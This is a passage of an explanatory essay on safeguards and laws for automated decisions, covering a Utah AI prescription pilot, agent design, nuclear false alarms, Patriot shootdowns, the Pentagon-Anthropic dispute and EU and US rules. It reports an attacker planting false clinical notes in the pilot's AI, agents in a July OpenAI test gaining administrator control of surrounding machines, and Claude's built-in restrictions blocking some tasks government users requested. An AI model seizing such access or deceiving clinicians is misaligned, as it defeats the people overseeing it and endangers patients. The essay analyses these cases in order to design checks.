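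If that block works as described, it is a good example of an independent rule check, because it holds even when someone has deceived the model. It would not stop a tripled dose of a permitted drug. To stop that, the pharmacy's system would need to reject any renewal that differs from the last dispensed dose. Mindgard also found a way to put false information into the clinical notes that go to a physician for approval, which could mislead the physician as well as the software. The state's office concluded that the pilot's safeguards make harm to "typical users" unlikely, but that conclusion does not cover attackers.

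Utah has a fallback that needs no AI. State rules let a pharmacist dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last supplied. Patients could therefore keep taking most medicines if Doctronic's service failed.

By October 2026, three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, had pilots in Utah, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the federal drug regulator has signalled it does not plan to intervene. TechTarget cites Michelle Mello of Stanford, who warns that suppliers may change a tool substantially after a customer has accepted it. Staged handover can guard against this if a major change returns the system to full supervision, because 1,250 good results from one version are weak evidence of how the next will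 perform.

### When the system chooses its own steps

Several of these safeguards are harder to apply to an AI agent. A prescription program follows much the same path each time, so physicians can review a representative sample of what it does. If an agent picks one of five actions at each of ten steps, it can take 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, paths. A trial of 250 cases can test only a tiny fraction of them, so the organisation has to rely more on limits that apply whichever path the agent takes.

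Checking each action separately can also miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. An agent at the rent agency may be allowed to read a tenant's file and to send e-mail, but together these permissions let it e-mail the file to a stranger. The check needs to consider what the agent has already done. For example, it could block e-mail to new addresses once the agent has opened a confidential file.

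An agent can also cause harm by leaving out options. It might offer a clerk three lawful ways to settle a claim but omit a hardship payment that would suit the tenant better. A check on the clerk's final choice would find nothing wrong. In *Towards Selection as Power*, de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026) propose that a separate program should generate the options and control which ones people see. Their design accepts taking no action as a legitimate result and stops visibly when something fails. In their simulated financial cases, the agent could no longer determine the outcome, but the selection still favoured some options over others.

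Rate limits have to cover all agents together. If 1,000 agents may each make 10 payments an hour, together they can make 10,000 an hour without any agent exceeding its limit. The counter and the stop switch must also run on a system the agents cannot change, because the agents in OpenAI's July test gained administrator control of some of the machines around them.

Stopping an agent midway can cause harm. If the agent has closed a tenant's old claim but not yet opened the new one, she has no claim. Engineers can prevent this by grouping such steps so that either all take effect or none do, as banks do with transfers between accounts. This does not work for an e-mail or an outside payment, which the agency cannot take back, so those steps should come last and get the strictest checks.

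## Decisions that rules reserve for people

A reserving rule forbids an organisation from handing a particular decision to software, however accurate the software is. It differs from the technical limits described above, which allow software to decide but reduce the harm from its bad decisions.

To follow a rule that reserves a decision for people, an organisation has to know what counts as a decision by a person, and the rules differ on this. Some require only that a person chose to switch the system on. Others require a person to approve each action or to examine the evidence personally. Most reserve only the choice itself, so software may still gather and analyse everything the person sees.

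It is harder to check that a person made a decision than that she signed it. The rent agency's log can show that a clerk confirmed 500 refusals, but not whether she read the files. An inspector could count how often she disagreed with the software. If the software is wrong in 2% of files and a careful clerk catches 70% of its errors, a careful clerk would disagree about 7 times in 500. The chance that she would never disagree is less than 1 in 1,000, so complete agreement strongly suggests that a clerk is approving refusals without reading the files. The test works only if someone has measured the software's error rate.

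A reserved decision can also become a formality without anyone breaking the rule. If the agency doubles the number of files each clerk handles, clerks will probably rely more on the software, but their signatures won't show the change.

### Nuclear warnings and the decision to launch

The decision to use nuclear weapons is the one that governments most readily agree to reserve for people. Nobody can undo a launch, and computers have wrongly reported attacks. Two of the cases below happened at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks.

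| Date | False report | Technical cause |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A large Soviet missile attack on North America | Data simulating an attack, meant for testing, entered NORAD's live warning system |
| 3 and 6 June 1980 | Two missiles, then changing and much larger numbers | A faulty chip in a NORAD communications computer |
| 26 September 1983 | Five US missiles, one after another | Sunlight on high clouds looked like rocket exhaust to Soviet satellites |

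In 1980, a failing 46-cent chip at NORAD caused a false warning of a missile attack. NORAD constantly tested its lines to other command posts by sending messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip turned some of the zeros into 2s. US bomber crews started their engines before officers dismissed the warning.

People controlled the launch decision in all three cases, but they also had evidence that had not passed through the faulty part. In 1979 and 1980 officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no attack. In 1983 Petrov's job was to judge the warning, which belonged to the analysis stage, and he did not hold the launch decision. If software had done his job, Soviet leaders could have kept full control of the launch and still had only minutes to decide how to respond to a false report.

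Separate sensors make such a report much less likely. Suppose satellites and radars each raise one false alarm a year, lasting 10 minutes, at independent times. The two alarms would overlap about once in 26,000 years (1 per year × 1 per year × (10 + 10) minutes). This protection disappears if a single computer relays both signals and can put the same error into each.

In November 2024 US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US, Britain and France had made a broader commitment in 2022 that covered actions critical to "informing" and executing such decisions. That wording would cover Petrov's job, which the 2024 statement might not. Both are political statements without inspections, and outsiders could hardly verify either because states keep their warning and command systems secret.

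US law is also weaker than a ban. The defence act that Biden signed in December 2024 states as policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the President's nuclear decisions. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 goes further and would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Unlike a separate Senate bill, the draft would not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. Liang considered the draft's path through Congress uncertain.

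### The Patriot incidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

On 23 March 2003, a battery's software classified a British Tornado returning to base as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The software's criteria for that category were too broad, and the battery received no identification signal from the aircraft. The battery also had no link to the wider command network, which could have corrected the mistake. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired at the aircraft.

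On 2 April another battery's system reported a missile that did not exist, and its interceptors hit a US Navy F/A-18. According to Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, the commander told the crew to ready the launchers but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode and fired by itself.

A rule requiring human approval might have saved the Navy pilot, but it would not have saved the Tornado's crew, because a person approved that shot, relying on the software's label.

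Allied flights also far outnumbered the missiles that operators were watching for. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later counted 9 Iraqi ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 allied flights. If the software misclassified only one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about 4 false alarms alongside 9 real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong.

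### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

US policy on autonomous weapons rests on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. An extract from the 2012 version, published by the Federation of American Scientists, lists coding errors and enemy cyberattacks among the causes of failure.

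All weapon systems must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The report explains that a person must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but the weapon can then operate by itself, so the rule does not require a human in the loop. A commander could therefore satisfy it by sending a drone to search an area and strike a target she never sees.

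The directive does not clearly define "appropriate". Some flexibility is reasonable, since it covers both drones that hunt vehicles and ships' defences against missiles, but vague wording makes a breach hard to prove. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a bill from Senator Mark Kelly, is more specific. It refers to a person's ability to supervise, intervene in or terminate the use of force, which describes a human on the loop, but it adds the qualifier "when appropriate given system design".

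Outsiders can barely tell whether the directive works. It requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through this review. Either no proposal had met the criteria, or officials had waived the review, which the directive allows for "urgent military need". The Pentagon later told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on reviews of particular weapons.

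In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about a separate set of "responsible AI" guidelines. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements did not match the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The division that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled 3 of its 10 posts. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, but the Pentagon would rely on monitoring to find out if human judgement had become nominal.

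The directive is under revision. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire, and that adversaries might trigger such incidents to turn host countries against US bases.

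Other documents suggest that policy is moving toward more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported that, according to a targeting manual the Pentagon revised in April, the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since ordered officials to plan a command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

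The Senate committee's draft would make the existing rule easier to check. Liang reports that it would require weapons to record how they selected targets and the Pentagon to log failures and near misses. An investigator could then compare what the operator knew with what the weapon did. However, the Pentagon's budget request would cut by two thirds the funding for its independent testing office, which would have to verify these systems.

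### Anthropic's limits on its own model

A supplier can also try to reserve a decision for people. In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to require that suppliers allow "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

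On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security under two laws. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering its options, including a review by the full court.

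The majority considered the risk that a system stops when someone needs it. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who accepted that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". Claude's built-in restrictions had already blocked some tasks that government users requested. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to address threats such as foreign sabotage, not a US company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

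Katsas's concern was reasonable, because a refusal that a crew does not expect could lead to deaths in combat. But the parties could deal with much of that risk by writing down the restrictions and testing them before deployment, so that commanders would know not to rely on the blocked uses. The dispute is therefore mainly about who may set the limits. The government's answer, in the June memorandum, is that no company may have the ability to disable a military AI system, or prevent its use, without federal knowledge and approval.

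Even if Anthropic wins, its restriction will not protect anyone from a weapon that runs on another company's model. A supplier's limit also holds only as long as the contract or training behind it does, and the people it protects have no way to enforce it.

### The Geneva talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines and blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. At a review conference that ended on 21 November, the parties instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

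About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, but the US, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported, citing Reuters. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. The parties also disagree about how to define human control. At a session in March, several countries pressed for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

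The supporters could leave the convention and negotiate elsewhere, as others did to ban landmines in 1997. In October, 163 states in a UN committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument. A treaty would therefore probably attract many signatures, but the military powers that objected in Geneva could decline to join.

Compliance with any treaty would be hard to verify. The same drone may be able to attack under remote control or by itself, depending on its software, so inspectors could not tell which by looking at it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how much people were involved in a particular attack. Records of who selected each target would help, but few armed forces will want to show them to a rival.

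### Credit and Article 22

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their views and contest the decision.

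The word "solely" leaves a gap. A lender could have a computer score each applicant and an employee confirm each result, then claim that a person had decided.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that otherwise neither company would owe her Article 22's protection, and the bank usually could not explain a score it had not calculated. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so she did not have to invoke it to be protected.

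The SCHUFA ruling changes the test from who signed the decision to how much the credit score influenced it. A court can check this by looking at how often the bank lends to people with poor scores, but the ruling sets no threshold percentage. If a bank follows the score in 95% of cases, its staff may be deferring to the score, or the score may be good.

### Dismissal and SB 947

Under a California law that takes effect on 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated decision system to dismiss or discipline workers, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts SB 947* (2026). If they rely "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate its output using the data behind it or other information, such as personnel files or witness interviews. An employer that cannot corroborate the output may not use it against the worker.

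The law requires more than a signature, because the reviewer has to find support for the result. But it lets her use the same data as the software. Suppose a warehouse scanner misses a tenth of the parcels a worker packs, and the software recommends dismissing him for being slow. The scanner's log will support the recommendation because it omits the same parcels. The reviewer would be more likely to find the error by counting his parcels for an hour.

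The law gives workers some help in proving a violation. An employer that primarily relied on software must tell the worker so in writing and, if asked, describe the data it used about the worker. Once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on it or that it obeyed the law. But the law does not define "primarily relies", and an employer that believes it did not primarily rely on software will send no notice.

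The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review costs $100 in staff time, an employer that considers only the penalty saves money by skipping it unless the chance of being caught exceeds one in five. The state's Labor Commissioner can also order temporary relief and go to court, which could cost an employer much more. The law does not cover gig workers, whose work often depends on software. Colorado's law and California's separate privacy rules on automated decisions cover more kinds of decisions but impose different duties.

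### Arbitration: a Quebec ruling and SB 574

In August 2025 a Montreal arbitrator, a private judge whom the parties choose, rejected a claim against the health authority Santé Québec. His award cited three court cases, an academic article and another arbitral award, none of which existed, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. It also cited a real decision that did not support his point.

Quebec's Superior Court annulled an arbitration award on 22 April 2026. *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026) reports that the court found the arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power" by basing his reasoning on sources that AI had made up. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2026) traces the ruling to the maxim "he who decides must hear", which means that a party has had a hearing only if the person who heard her also decides. According to Arbitration Matters' *Québec*,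 the court did not treat the use of AI as a sufficient ground for annulment in itself.

The losing side could prove its case because anyone can check whether a cited case exists. If the AI had cited real cases, the arbitrator might have handed over just as much of the decision without leaving any sign of it, whether the AI's reasoning was good or bad.

Under California's SB 574, from 1 January 2027 an arbitrator may not delegate "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). Arbitrators must also tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the case record (Mayer Brown, *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use*, 2026).

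"Any part" is strong wording, but it is unclear whether asking a chatbot to summarise 2,000 pages of evidence counts as delegation. An arbitrator who does this has handed over some of the analysis, and whatever the summary omits will probably not affect her decision. The ban may not cover a statistical model that only predicts a damages figure, because such a model is probably not generative AI, yet the figure could influence her more than a summary would.

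The American Arbitration Association offers a service that may test the ban. In construction disputes decided on documents alone, if both sides agree, its AI summarises their submissions and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft and revises it if necessary. Mayer Brown thinks consent and human review may not satisfy courts and legislatures that insist on a human decision. An arbitrator who read the submissions and reached a view before opening the draft could answer that objection much better than one who started from the draft.

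### When reserving is worth the cost

Supporters of rules that reserve decisions for people argue that someone must answer for a killing or a dismissal, and that software cannot. This is a good reason to name a responsible person, but that person can be responsible without approving every action. For example, a commander can answer for releasing a weapon that then picks its own targets. Requiring her to approve each target mainly makes her responsibility easier to prove, because she cannot then claim that she did not foresee the strike.

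The argument from dignity does not depend on accuracy. A worker who loses his job may feel wronged if nobody considered his side, even if the software was right. Another worker might prefer a consistent program to a manager with a grudge. Where people are free to refuse, as in the construction disputes, consent can settle whether software may decide. A job applicant who needs the work is less free to refuse, and the target of a weapon does not consent.

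Irreversibility is a stronger reason to reserve a decision for people, because a pause for human judgement gives time to find errors. Opponents reply that a pause can be fatal during an attack. A missile that flies at 1,000 metres a second and appears on a ship's radar at 20 kilometres will arrive in 20 seconds. An officer who needs 10 seconds to judge each target can deal with two missiles in a salvo of ten, and the other eight get through.

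This is a convincing case for automatic missile defence, but not for automatic nuclear launch. A country with missiles on submarines can absorb a first strike and still retaliate, so its leaders can wait for confirmation of an attack. Even Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built to order retaliation if an attack had killed its leaders, reportedly left the last step to officers in a bunker. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes a similar distinction for other autonomous weapons. It would ban those that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict the rest. The restrictions would matter too, since a ban on targeting people would not cover the Patriots, which were defensive weapons aimed at supposed missiles.

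The hardest objection to reserving civil decisions for people is that people make mistakes. The experiments on people and AI working together suggest that if software makes fewer mistakes, reserving the decision will harm some of those the rule should protect. Such a rule can still reduce errors if the person can get information that the software lacks, as the compliance officers did before Robodebt.

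Nominal approval arises partly because reviewers have too many decisions to make, so a rule that reserves fewer decisions may protect people better. Deciding all of the rent agency's 1,000 or so daily refusals by hand, at 30 minutes each, would take about 63 clerks. If the agency employed ten, they would soon be approving refusals without properly reviewing the files. If 100 of those refusals would put an existing tenant's home at risk, seven clerks could decide those properly, with time to call each tenant.

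## Conditions the law sets on automated decisions

Most laws on automated decisions let software decide if the organisations behind it meet certain conditions. Some conditions apply before the system goes live, such as testing it, and others apply for as long as it runs, such as keeping logs or reviewing a refusal when the applicant asks. This approach keeps the benefit of software that makes fewer mistakes than people, but an organisation can meet every condition on paper while its system keeps making wrong decisions.

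### A credit score under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for a longer list of high-risk ones. The list includes systems that score people's creditworthiness and systems that public authorities use to decide who receives benefits. The Act does not apply to military systems. If a software company sells the bank the model in the earlier loan example, the company, as provider, must build it to meet the Act's requirements, and the bank, as deployer, must use it properly.

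Under Article 9, the company must manage risks throughout the model's life. It must identify foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and rights, reduce them through design where it can, and test the model against measures it chose in advance. The article concerns harm to people, so it doesn't cover the bank's own losses on bad loans. It would cover the harm to reliable applicants if a model trained during a recession kept refusing them after the economy recovered, which might happen. Recessions are foreseeable, so the company should test for this and tell the bank what to watch for. Article 9 sets no maximum error rate, and the company judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

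Under Article 12, the system must also record events automatically so that people can trace problems later. Deployers must keep these logs for an appropriate period of at least six months. An employer that kept its hiring software's logs for only six months could delete them before a rejected applicant found a lawyer. Banks follow financial record-keeping rules instead.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, override a score and stop the system in a safe state. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, though the trial of physicians trained in AI suggests that awareness alone may not achieve much. The article does not require anyone to measure what share of the system's errors the overseers catch.

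Under Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, robustness "may" come from duplicate systems, including "backup or fail-safe plans". This wording permits fallback mechanisms but does not require them, although *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the article as mandating them. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits the Act's high-risk articles into separate statements and leaves out seven that use "may", because such statements create no obligation. The bank therefore cannot assume that a compliant scoring system comes with a backup.

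The wording on attacks is firmer. Systems must resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance", and the article lists poisoned training data as one threat. The company in the earlier example would need some defence against the 600 invented repayment records. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that this duty concerns how a deployed system behaves under interference, not theft of the underlying model.

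Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of protection, but it remains unclear how much is enough. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that such a general duty needs to be complemented by detailed standards. Article 15 also requires limits on bias from feedback loops in systems that keep learning. Credit scoring is prone to such loops because the bank gets no repayment data on applicants it refuses.

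The bank's duties come from the European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024). The bank must follow the company's instructions and assign oversight to competent, trained people who have authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a risk, and tell applicants that it uses AI. If the company leaves recessions out of its instructions, the bank can follow them all and still miss the problem.

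### Later dates, and an exemption for older systems

These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The European Union explained that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the rules.

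The regulation also clarifies an exemption for systems already on the market, which need to comply only if their design changes significantly after the new date. One sale before that date is enough to exempt the whole model. If the company sells its scoring system to a single bank in November 2027, it can sell unchanged copies to a hundred others in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements.

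This exemption could discourage improvements. A model trained before a recession may need retraining, but if retraining counts as a significant change, the company must then comply in full. Some companies may prefer to keep an outdated model. The rent agency could not delay compliance indefinitely, because systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them.

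### What applies in the meantime

A bank that scores applicants today must still obey the AI Act's bans and its duty, loosened by the Omnibus, to support staff's understanding of AI. Article 22 of the GDPR also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. A newer EU directive on consumer credit, due to apply from 20 November 2026, gives applicants a right to an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses them automatically.

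The most demanding rules on outages come from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. DORA covers information systems whether or not they use AI. A bank must identify the systems behind its critical functions, back up their data, and test its recovery plans at least once a year. It must also have a plan for leaving any supplier that supports those functions. Supervisors also require some firms, chosen mainly for their importance, to undergo a realistic simulated cyberattack, normally every three years.

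The European Commission's detailed rules under DORA require recovery plans to consider scenarios such as natural disasters, widespread power cuts, the loss of a data centre, the failure of a supplier and the absence of essential staff. A bank with two data centres in the same city would have to consider a heatwave like the one that disabled both data centres at the London hospitals in 2022.

DORA also requires firms to give supervisors a register of their technology contracts. Together, these registers let supervisors see which suppliers firms share, which no single bank can see. In November 2025, EU supervisors used the registers to designate 19 critical suppliers, including the largest cloud companies, and they now oversee all 19 directly.

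However, DORA does little to establish whether a credit score is right. A bank could recover from a fire within an hour, as planned, and still wrongly refuse the same applicants as before.

### Colorado and California

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive law on discrimination in high-stakes automated decisions. The law would have required deployers to adopt risk-management policies and assess each system's impact every year, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). The state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, relies mainly on notices and a right to review. From 1 January 2027 it covers decisions on education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits, with broad exceptions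 for insurers and health-care providers that other laws already regulate.

Colorado's AI law applies when software "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) explains that the law has no general exemption for organisations whose staff review each output. A lender therefore has to comply even if a loan officer approves every result. The law exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for a person, although what a summary omits can affect the decision.

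The lender must tell applicants that it uses such software. If it refuses someone, it must explain within 30 days, in plain language, what part the software played. The applicant can then correct false information about herself and ask a person to reconsider. That person must have the training and authority to change the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not default to the software's output. In the rent example, the clerk would have to go back to the payslips, where she could find the wage that the software had counted twice.

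The applicant can correct a fact but not a score or prediction, so if the model's output is wrong despite accurate data, she has to rely on the human review. The lender must provide that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the law does not specify how much time the reviewer needs.

Suppliers must tell deployers about significant updates, but only "within a reasonable time", which could mean after the update takes effect. The law does not require them to test an update first.

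California's privacy regulations on automated decisions apply only to technology that "replaces or substantially replaces" human decision-making. If a reviewer understands the output, considers other relevant information and has authority to change the decision, the system is probably outside these rules. A business that uses covered technology must notify people and let them opt out, though it can often offer a human appeal instead of the opt-out. The regulations cover businesses, so a public rent agency would be exempt. California's privacy law also excludes much of the data that lenders hold under federal financial law.

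Lawyers disagree about when existing users must comply. The Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) gives 1 January 2027, while Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner gives 1 April. A business would be safer working to the earlier date. California's separate rules on dismissal and discipline, SB 947, follow in July.

California's approach gives businesses a reason to employ a real reviewer, which helps if the reviewer finds errors. But a reviewer could meet the test and still catch only a fifth of them, as the inexperienced radiologists did in the mammogram experiment. Colorado's law protects the applicant even then, but it gives a lender less reason to pay for careful review before each decision, because the lender has the same duties with or without it.

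### The federal challenge to state laws

In December 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the order's effect depends largely on the courts.

Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado over the 2024 law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes the department's intervention as the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the order. xAI argued that the law would force it to change how its Grok model answers questions. The Justice Department objected that the law tried to prevent discrimination but exempted the use of AI to increase diversity. The replacement law contains neither the anti-discrimination duty nor the exemption,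 so this objection is now much weaker. The argument that mandatory disclosures are compelled speech could still apply to the new notices.

On 27 April a federal magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and Colorado. Under it, the state's attorney general may not begin enforcement or investigations until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI must make that request within 28 days after the state adopts its final rules. If Colorado adopted the rules on 1 January 2027, xAI used all 28 days and the court took three months to rule, enforcement could not begin before mid-May.

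The order also covers the replacement law, but accounts differ on whether companies can later be penalized for violations committed while enforcement is on hold. According to The Legal 500, the order bars enforcement against anything a company does in that period, which would protect that conduct permanently. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) describes only a pause, after which the attorney general could presumably pursue earlier violations. Under either account, the law remains valid and its duties begin on 1 January.

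### Federal agencies' own systems

The White House budget office set conditions for the government's own AI in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. The memo covers "high-impact" systems, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using one, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. During use, the agency must monitor it, train its operators and give people a way to appeal. Where feasible, the system must also have a fail-safe.

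Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously impede the agency's work. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems. Its "principal basis" test is also narrower than Colorado's. A score that a federal official weighs equally with four other pieces of evidence might not count as high-impact, but in Colorado it would probably be material.

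Mondaq reports that the Justice Department called the compliance framework of Colorado's 2024 law unduly burdensome. The federal government itself requires impact assessments from every agency that uses high-impact AI. It can reasonably hold its own agencies to a higher standard than private companies, but this requirement makes it harder to argue that impact assessments are unworkable for a large lender.

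### Which failures the rules cover

AI laws mostly address wrong outputs from a running system. Some also address attacks, but protection against natural disasters comes almost entirely from other laws.

| Rules | Software faults | Cyberattacks | Natural disasters and infrastructure loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Testing, logs, oversight and resilience to errors | Resilience to tampering and poisoned data | Not named; backups optional |
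| DORA | Testing and control of changes | Security controls and simulated attacks | Named in the detailed rules |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notice of updates, correction of data, review after a refusal | No security duty | No continuity duty |
| California's automated-decision rules | Notice, opt-out or appeal | Left to separate security rules | No continuity duty |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | Testing, monitoring and a fail-safe where practicable | Mainly left to federal security law | Mainly left to federal continuity rules |

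The laws also don't cover all software faults. The AI Act excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, and the federal memorandum appears to do the same. Robodebt's averaging software was such a program, so probably neither would have applied to it. Colorado's broader definition would include it, but the state defines a deployer as a person "doing business in Colorado", so it is unclear whether a public agency counts, even though public benefits are on the law's list.

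The European Union's summary of the risks behind the AI Act's high-risk requirements lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and attacks by third parties, but not fires or floods. Article 15 mentions faults in the environment where a system operates, and a court might read that to include a power cut. A deployer planning for a flood would be unwise to rely on that reading.

Other laws fill part of the gap. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires many hospitals, energy companies and government bodies to plan for backups and disaster recovery. US federal agencies must plan for the continuity of their information systems. An ordinary employer that uses hiring software may have no similar duty.

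Even a good recovery law can fail to protect people waiting for a decision. An agency might restore its servers within a week, as its plan required, while tenants went without rent money. To prevent this, the law would have to require a safe state for payments during an outage as well as a recovery plan.

### Too costly, or too weak?

Businesses complained that Colorado's 2024 law imposed broad duties to manage risk and assess impact, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). In Europe, lawmakers accepted that late standards had made the AI Act harder to comply with than they expected. Companies can't sensibly design products to meet unpublished standards, so the late standards were a reasonable argument for some delay.

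Critics of the rules' cost can also cite Schnitzer and colleagues, who identified 87 requirements in the AI Act's high-risk articles. Four raters with backgrounds in AI classified only a minority as directly addressing risks specific to AI. Most required an organisation to run a process or produce a document, such as instructions that include the provider's contact details. The researchers all work for Siemens, which has an interest in how heavy these duties are, but they describe their counting rules well enough for others to repeat the count. However, the count does not measure cost or usefulness, and a single document that exposed an unlawful rule like Robodebt's would justify a great deal of paperwork.

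The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner warns that Colorado's new duties may greatly reduce the time that employers save with hiring software. The reduction depends on how many applicants ask for a review. If reading an application takes five minutes, an employer that uses the software to reject 480 of 500 applicants saves about 42 hours. The employer can send the notices automatically, but if a tenth of the rejected applicants ask for a review and each review takes 20 minutes, the reviews take 16 hours, more than a third of the time saved.

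Other critics think the law does too little. Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) reports that when the court order suspended enforcement, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, objected that Colorado had again delayed protecting people from documented harms. The same complaint applies to the EU, where the 16-month delay will leave applicants without the AI Act's protection against a bad credit score until at least December 2027.

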